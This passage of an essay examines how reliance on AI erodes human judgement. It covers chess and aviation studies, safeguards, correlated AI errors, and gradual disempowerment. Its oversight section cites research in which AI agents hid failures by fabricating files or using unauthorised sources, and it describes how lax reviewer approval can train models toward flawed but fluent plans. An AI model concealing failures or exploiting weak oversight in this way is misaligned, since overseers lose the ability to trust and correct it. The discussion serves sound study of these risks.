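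Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested a similar worry in chess. In their experiment, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, more than 200 students from chess clubs trained on an app for 12 weeks. Everyone received automatic tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help, including the best next move. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap remained weeks after training ended.

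The students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the games less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would have cut their gain from 64% to about 49%. Their actual gain was smaller, so they probably also learned less from each game. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were hard but within their ability. Help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference.

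Students who could request tips by pressing a button knew that it was bad for their chess, but they went from about 5 requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. More skilled players were no better at resisting it. The button did less harm to those who had spent more time on chess before the study, but it still harmed them. When researchers asked these students what kind of training they would like in future, the most popular answer (40%) was no tips at all, according to Glessmer (2026).

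*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) explains why people might rather not have an option, using a model in which resisting temptation takes effort. This preference is odd in standard economics, where more choice can't make anyone worse off. In the model, AI can harm even someone who never uses it, because resisting it takes effort. AI can also lead people to acquire more skill in some cases, so the model doesn't imply that banning it is always best.

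### Whether games are a fair guide to work

*AI's creative bargain* in Korea JoongAng Daily quotes the novelist Chang Kang-myoung, who believes that what happened in Go will happen in many other industries. But Go differs from other work in two important ways. Competitive players have to find their moves without help, so they can't compete without their own skill, whereas a client who wants a sound contract may not care who drafted it. Players also find out within hours whether they won, and can then review every mistake with a program. A manager who hires the wrong person may never learn how the other candidate would have done.

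Most players also chose the game because they enjoy thinking about it, whereas few people do routine work such as expense reports for that reason. Go and chess therefore show that people can keep and even improve their judgement alongside a far better machine, but only where they have a strong reason to.

Banning AI in competition isn't enough by itself to preserve judgement, because what people do in practice matters too. The students in the chess trial expected to play people without help, and one of them told the researchers that the help button wouldn't win those games, but they still pressed it while practising. Most jobs also have no equivalent of a match in which AI could be banned.

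### Answering before the AI does

Employers and designers could try to supply the missing reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists more than a dozen measures for people who supervise AI agents, and separates those that keep someone engaged in the moment from those that maintain skill over time. The paper doesn't test any of the measures, but the distinction is useful because a measure can do one without the other.

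Institutions can require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have a view of their own to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two related ones, a delay before the AI's advice and a button to request it, on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. When the results were pooled, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

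Professionals who record an answer before seeing the AI's may simply become more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This would make them less accurate if the AI were right often enough. Recording an answer first took them no extra time.

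There is little evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice preserves skill. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), using similar decisions about food. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but learned nothing. People who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, did learn. In the study of health claims that Trattner summarises, people who recorded a judgement first also did no better when they later worked alone.

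These experiments were short, though. A radiologist who seriously commits to a reading of every scan for ten years gets a lot of practice, which should help preserve her judgement. But she can also satisfy the rule by clicking "normal" and waiting for the AI's reading.

### Practising without automation

Aviation has required practice for longer than any other field. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Its rules also require airline pilots to use a simulator to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand and recovering from dangerous positions.

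Recent practice seems to help people keep a skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The amount of recent hand flying predicted performance better than total experience did. The researchers didn't assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. No randomised trial has shown how much skill the FAA's rules preserve.

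The rules could also target the wrong skill, since hand-flying a landing does little to exercise the navigation and planning that pilots in Casner and colleagues' study found hardest. Practice on ordinary flights is hard to enforce, too. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

The Polish doctors are a more worrying case. They still worked without AI on some days, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Park and colleagues' simulated practice rule can't show how much would be enough, because that depends on how fast people forget.

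As AI improves, workers give up more output when they practise without it. The table shows how much output a worker loses by working without AI one day in five, assuming that her speed without AI stays the same.

| Output with AI, compared with working alone | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 5 times | 16% |
| 10 times | 18% |

The loss can't exceed 20%, since she still works with AI on the other four days. Practising on a simulator or old cases would be safer for clients and patients, but it would produce nothing useful that day.

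### Planting errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Anyone checking an AI that is nearly always right faces the same difficulty, because its errors are rare.

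To help screeners catch rare weapons, airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. An employer could plant mistakes in an AI's reports in the same way. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained some of their 24 participants with a diagnostic aid that occasionally failed, and those participants checked the aid's advice more carefully afterwards.

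Planting errors also lets an employer measure what share of mistakes a worker catches, which ordinary work can't show. An AI that is right 98% of the time makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and nobody may know which answers are wrong. An employer who plants 20 mistakes knows how many of them a worker caught. But with so few mistakes, a worker who catches 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, so one drill can't show that she has got slightly worse since last year.

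As Mitchell and colleagues point out, this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and employers might use the results to judge staff rather than to help them. Workers would then have a reason to learn what planted mistakes look like instead of how to spot real ones. Someone also has to make sure a planted mistake never reaches a patient or a customer. Drills have improved how well people check an AI's answer when they can see it, but there is no comparable evidence that drills preserve the ability to do the work without AI.

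### Assistants that hold back

An assistant could give a hint or ask a question before answering, which leaves the person some of the work. There is better evidence that this helps people perform later without the assistant than there is for drills or for making people answer first. The chess students who couldn't ask for the best move ended up much stronger than those who could. The hint-giving tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey didn't lower exam scores as the plain chatbot did, but it didn't raise them either.

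These experiments involved learners, and it isn't clear that the same design would suit a doctor with a full waiting room. Researchers also haven't shown which kind of restraint works best. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how often they can ask, but her chess trial didn't compare these. Ideally, an assistant would help freely with tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from and hold back on those in between. That would require an accurate estimate of each person's ability.

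OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, gives only ambiguous support for this. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, now lists human agency as one of five values. But its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and it treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. If a student clearly instructs a model to write her essay, the model could respect her agency by writing it, or by instead helping her learn to write essays herself.

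The value probably matters most when people say in advance what they want. A student could tell the assistant on Sunday not to write her essays, and it could refuse when she asks for one on Thursday night. The chess students wanted no tips, which suggests that some people would choose this. To find out whether such a setting protects judgement, OpenAI could offer it to a random half of willing users and test both halves without AI six months later.

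### Making people explain their work

Schools and professions can also require people to show that they understand what they submit. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each paper must now include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public under their names. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

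A proof can be correct even if none of its authors can explain why. According to STOC, its previous edition had already offered authors an optional AI check of their mathematics. A video tests whether an author can explain her proof, which such a check can't do, and knowing she will have to make one gives her a reason to study the proof. But she could also rehearse a script that the AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but a 15-minute conversation about each of the 1,665 submissions on STOC's public list in November 2026 would take more than 400 hours.

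It's too early to know whether the videos will make authors understand their papers better, but there is evidence that being tested helps people remember. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students either reread a short passage or try to recall it. A week later, those who had practised recalling it remembered 56% of its ideas, while those who had reread it remembered 42%. Remembering a passage takes much less judgement than defending a proof, but both require people to produce something without looking it up.

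### Who bears the cost

People have the most reason to avoid the measures with the best evidence. Regular practice and assistants that withhold answers have both been associated with better unaided performance later, and for learners that evidence comes from randomised experiments. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer, or planting errors in its output, has mostly changed what people do at the time. These two measures are popular proposals partly because people still get to see the AI's answer.

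All of these safeguards are hard to maintain because they make AI less convenient. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that protected them from relying too much on AI, and Shen and Tamkin had trouble stopping programmers from using AI even for a single experiment. A company whose assistant makes users think may also lose them to a competitor with a less demanding assistant.

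Employers face a similar problem. Suppose two law firms charge the same fees, AI doubles a lawyer's output, and one firm reserves one day of its five-day week for unaided work. That firm produces 10% less than its rival this year. Its lawyers will be better in ten years, but the rival can then hire them. The firm might still come out ahead if clients could see the difference in quality, but they would often need a good lawyer's help to judge it. If most firms reason this way, each will leave the training to the others.

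A rule that binds every competitor removes most of this disadvantage. The FAA can require simulator training because the requirement applies to all US airlines, and because crashes are public, which keeps up the pressure for it. STOC can ask for a video because researchers want the prestige of appearing there. A medical or legal licensing body could go further and test unaided judgement whenever it renews a licence. Employers would then have to let staff practise, but could choose how.

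That would cover only people who need a licence. People don't need one to manage a team, vote or raise children, and few would want a regulator to require it. In those parts of life, people have to choose to do some of the thinking themselves. The chess students show how hard that is when the button is available, even for people who know what they lose by using it.

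## If AI judges better than people, would the loss be a catastrophe?

Safeguards cost money and are inconvenient, so they are worth having only if people would lose something important without them. If every safeguard failed and people handed nearly all their judgements to an AI that judged better than they ever did, their lives might well improve. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. A loss of skill meets neither standard unless it leads to some further disaster, or judgement is so valuable in itself that losing it would be disastrous.

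### The case for letting AI decide

A doctor who overrules a more accurate AI to keep her skills sharp puts her patients at greater risk. Krook, who opposes this kind of reliance on AI, cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. At that rate, 100 injury claims would become 8, and it would be hard to justify the other 92 as a way to keep people in practice at driving.

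Keeping a person involved doesn't always help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied a great deal, and most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's. But people who correct an AI that is nearly always right can easily introduce more errors than they fix.

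On this view, losing judgement is no worse than forgetting how to light a fire with flint. Hardly anyone can do that now, and it doesn't matter while there are matches. People have also long depended on one another's skills. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces clips in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that human capability lies in networks as well as in individuals. No single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others who each know a part. An AI could be a very good new member of the network.

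But anyone can see whether a match has lit or a pencil writes, while a person without the relevant expertise often can't tell a good diagnosis or public budget from a bad one by looking at it. Most patients already trust doctors they can't assess themselves, but other doctors can, and so can a court with expert witnesses. The comparison with flint is much weaker if nobody is left who can assess the AI.

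### Whether a reliable tool is part of the mind

A more philosophical defence is that people who rely on a tool have lost nothing. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Rotating a block on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a block on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so on this view pressing the button is part of their thinking.

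In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address.

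If an AI is like Otto's notebook, tests of unaided performance are misleading, because Otto would do badly without his notebook just as Inga would without part of her brain. Clark and Chalmers argue that a tool only has to be reliably available to count as part of a mind. It doesn't have to be something a person can take anywhere, since sleep and drink interrupt the brain too. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), which cites a 2025 paper by Clark, applies the idea to generative AI. A system that someone regularly uses to work through ideas may, under some conditions, be part of her thinking rather than a replacement for it.

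Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he accepts what it says automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They are unsure whether the last is necessary. A person's use of a general AI can have the first two features, but the third is a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that people shouldn't automatically accept the output of a system that is sometimes confidently wrong. It concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, and that the model isn't part of her mind in Clark and Chalmers's original sense.

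The fourth feature also separates remembering from judging. Otto had already accepted the museum's address when he wrote it down, but a woman who asks an AI whether to take a job gets a conclusion she has never considered. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person directs from within and what a tool does outside her. An AI that finishes her sentence may give her an opinion as well as help her express one.

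Even if the AI is part of her mind, she may not be thinking well. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is of Otto's, but he walks to the wrong street. The less she checks the AI, the better it meets the third condition, so it could become part of her mind because she had stopped judging what it told her.

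Under this theory, taking the tool away is also more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much morally as interfering with the person. If they are right, a company that changes or withdraws a popular AI may be altering millions of minds.

### Everyone wrong at the same time

When many people use the same AI, they can make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a reviewer decide whether a new kind of loan is safe. Each reviewer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The banks then replace all of them with a single AI that has a 1% chance of being wrong.

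| | 1,000 independent reviewers | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that get it wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Chance that every bank gets it wrong | Practically nil | 1% |
| Average harm, if harm is proportional to the number of errors | 50 | 10 |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of that number | 2,548 | 10,000 |

If each mistaken bank loses the same amount whatever the others do, the AI is five times better. But banks that fail together can bring down an economy. The AI becomes the worse choice if doubling the number of mistaken banks multiplies the harm by more than about 2.9. Unanimous mistakes also become likely over time, with a 63% chance of at least one in 100 decisions like this one.

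Independent reviewers can also vote, and a majority of three would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, less often than the AI. However, human reviewers are never fully independent. They read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks misjudged the same mortgages. If people would all be wrong together in 1% of cases anyway, the AI adds no extra risk of a shared failure and prevents many separate ones.

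A defender of reliance could also propose that a second AI check the first. If the first AI errs in 1% of cases and the second misses 1% of those errors, both fail together in one case in 10,000. If the second misses half of those errors because the two learned from similar data, both fail together in one case in 200. The second assumption may be closer to the truth. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Adding checkers therefore helps less than it seems to, unless people choose ones that fail in different ways. Gutoreva and colleagues also warn against treating AI as a single oracle and recommend drawing on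 diverse sources.

People can all make the same error even when their judgement is intact. A thousand excellent reviewers would repeat an AI's mistake if none of them checked its work, and people often stop checking an AI that is usually right. This can happen even if the AI isn't misaligned, that is, pursuing aims its users don't share. Lost judgement matters more after the error, when somebody has to notice that the loans are going bad and work out why.

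An outage is similar because everyone loses the AI at once. Even a partial loss of skill could then be dangerous in a hospital or a control room. Backup systems would help only if they were separate enough to survive whatever stopped the main one.

### Who could tell that the AI was wrong?

People who can't judge an AI's answers can't tell whether it is mistaken or pursuing aims of its own. Mitchell and colleagues worry that poor oversight could also make the next AI worse, because developers train AI partly on people's approval. An alert reviewer reads an AI agent's plan closely and sometimes rejects it, while a tired one approves it if it sounds fluent. If developers count every approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful.

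A partial loss of judgement is enough to start this loop. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of plans that are sound but awkward to read, and approves a flawed but smoothly written plan whenever she misses the flaw. If she catches half the flaws, she approves 50% of the flawed plans, so training favours the sound ones. If she catches only 10%, she approves 90% of the flawed plans, so training favours those instead. In this invented example, training starts to favour flawed plans once she catches fewer than 20% of the flaws, even though she may still have some judgement left.

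Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. The closest evidence, from Sharma and colleagues' study of how Claude users rated their conversations, is mixed. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AIs. That could weaken this loop, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also gives people less chance to correct the AI.

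The loop can start with an AI that has no aims of its own, because the AI only has to produce whatever people approve. An AI with aims of its own would be much more dangerous, particularly if it learned which failures people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid their failures by making up files or using sources other than the ones they were supposed to use.

A defender of reliance may say that people won't need to watch AI so closely once developers solve alignment. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown alignment can be solved, and that approval from tired or unskilled people is a poor way to achieve it. If the defender turns out to be right, oversight will have been a sensible precaution that wasn't needed. But people without judgement would have to take the AI's good intentions on trust.

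Other AIs could do much of the checking, which is a stronger reply here than it was for shared errors. A simple program can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the last, even if the person running it could never have found the proof. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks wherever no judgement is needed, and suggest that "guardian agents" could warn when a reviewer seems to be losing concentration.

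For harder questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AIs argue opposite sides while a person decides which has the better case. The person only has to recognise a flaw when the other AI points it out, rather than find it herself. But she still has to follow the argument, and neither AI will point out a flaw that both have missed. Someone also has to decide what the AI should do, because even a perfect proof is no use if it proves the wrong theorem.

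These methods might let a few thousand skilled people oversee AI on behalf of everyone else. Oversight could then survive even if most people lost their judgement, as long as the overseers kept theirs. But the overseers might well rely on AI more than anyone else because of their jobs, and if they alone lost their judgement, that could be enough to cause a disaster.

### Institutions that no longer need people

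Skilled overseers could keep an AI accurate without keeping it useful to ordinary people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and institutions can more easily ignore their votes and purchases.

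States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens than states that tax wages, so they have less reason to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. In the United States, about 60% of income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Most consumers can spend because they work. If wages fell close to zero and no other income replaced them, businesses would have little reason to produce what most people want.

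Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push ministries and companies to replace people with AI once their rivals did, even if each AI faithfully served the organisation running it and none seized power. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and a committee reviewing those laws might also need AI to understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they have less and less control over the economy and politics. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people can still afford necessities, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

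People could suffer either fate with their judgement intact. They lose power because institutions stop needing them, much as skilled weavers lost bargaining power to the power loom though they could still weave. Losing judgement would make things worse, since people who can't assess a law will struggle to organise against it. Disempowerment could also speed up the loss of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, possibly years before AI can do the job well.

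Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He also criticises Krook for imagining that nobody challenges the takeover of decisions. People may even act before they lose any control because they expect to lose it, just as customers can break a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to weaken it, because companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion.

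Jedlička shows that people are less likely to lose power smoothly than it seems, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He thinks the conflict itself could cause some of the worst disruption. His objection also assumes that people can judge their situation well enough to resist the right things, so it is weaker against a scenario in which they lose their judgement as well as their power.

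Defenders of reliance can also point to Norway, which has earned a great deal from oil for half a century and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can last if people build them before the money arrives. Governments could give everyone a share in AI companies, so that people had an income without wages. Citizens could also use their own AIs to read new laws and spot abuses, but a government that didn't need its citizens could still ignore their complaints.

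### Judging for oneself

Krook's argument is meant to hold even if the AI never errs or breaks down and always acts in people's interests. He thinks autonomy matters apart from the results it brings. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he describes autonomy partly as acting on what we want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be someone who doesn't smoke, and she governs herself when she acts on the second desire.

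Krook also describes a free person as someone who isn't subject to another's arbitrary power, which is why he compares people who live contentedly under AI to "happy slaves". Slave owners in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But on Krook's definition, slavery would be wrong even if the owners had been telling the truth, because a kind master can stop being kind at any time.

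In his most useful example, which is less extreme, a self-driving car won't take someone to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night because the roads are dangerous. The car may estimate the danger far better than she can, but it is partly up to her to decide how much danger the party is worth, as with the elderly patient's choice about a biopsy.

Krook's assumption that no reward could make up for losing autonomy is hard to believe. People give up control under anaesthetic, and many would sensibly give up driving if it meant 92% fewer injuries. More plausibly, judging for oneself has some value, which people should weigh against better results. A partial loss would then do limited harm and may be worth accepting. Whether a total loss would be a catastrophe depends on how much weight autonomy deserves, which no experiment can measure.

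The comparison with slavery also leaves out that people choose to take an AI's advice and can normally stop. A defender can say that delegating is an exercise of autonomy, like hiring an accountant. An AI can even strengthen self-government if the smoker asks it to help her quit. This is a good reply while she can still judge whether the arrangement suits her. If she loses that ability, she remains free to stop in principle but cannot work out whether she should, so she may no longer be renewing her choice each day but only following one she made years ago.

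Grey and Segerie describe a related danger, in which people are safe and comfortable but have no sense of purpose because AI does everything meaningful better than they do. They suggest that people might find new purposes or set artificial limits on AI. Chess tournaments already set such a limit by banning computer assistance. It may be harder, though, to feel that a medical career matters if patients would be safer without human doctors.

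The extended-mind defence would remove the problem by treating the AI's reasoning as the person's own. This is plausible if she set her own aims and would reject advice that conflicted with them, but less plausible if her aims also came from the AI. In that case, more AI checkers wouldn't help, because they could make the advice more accurate without making the decision any more hers.
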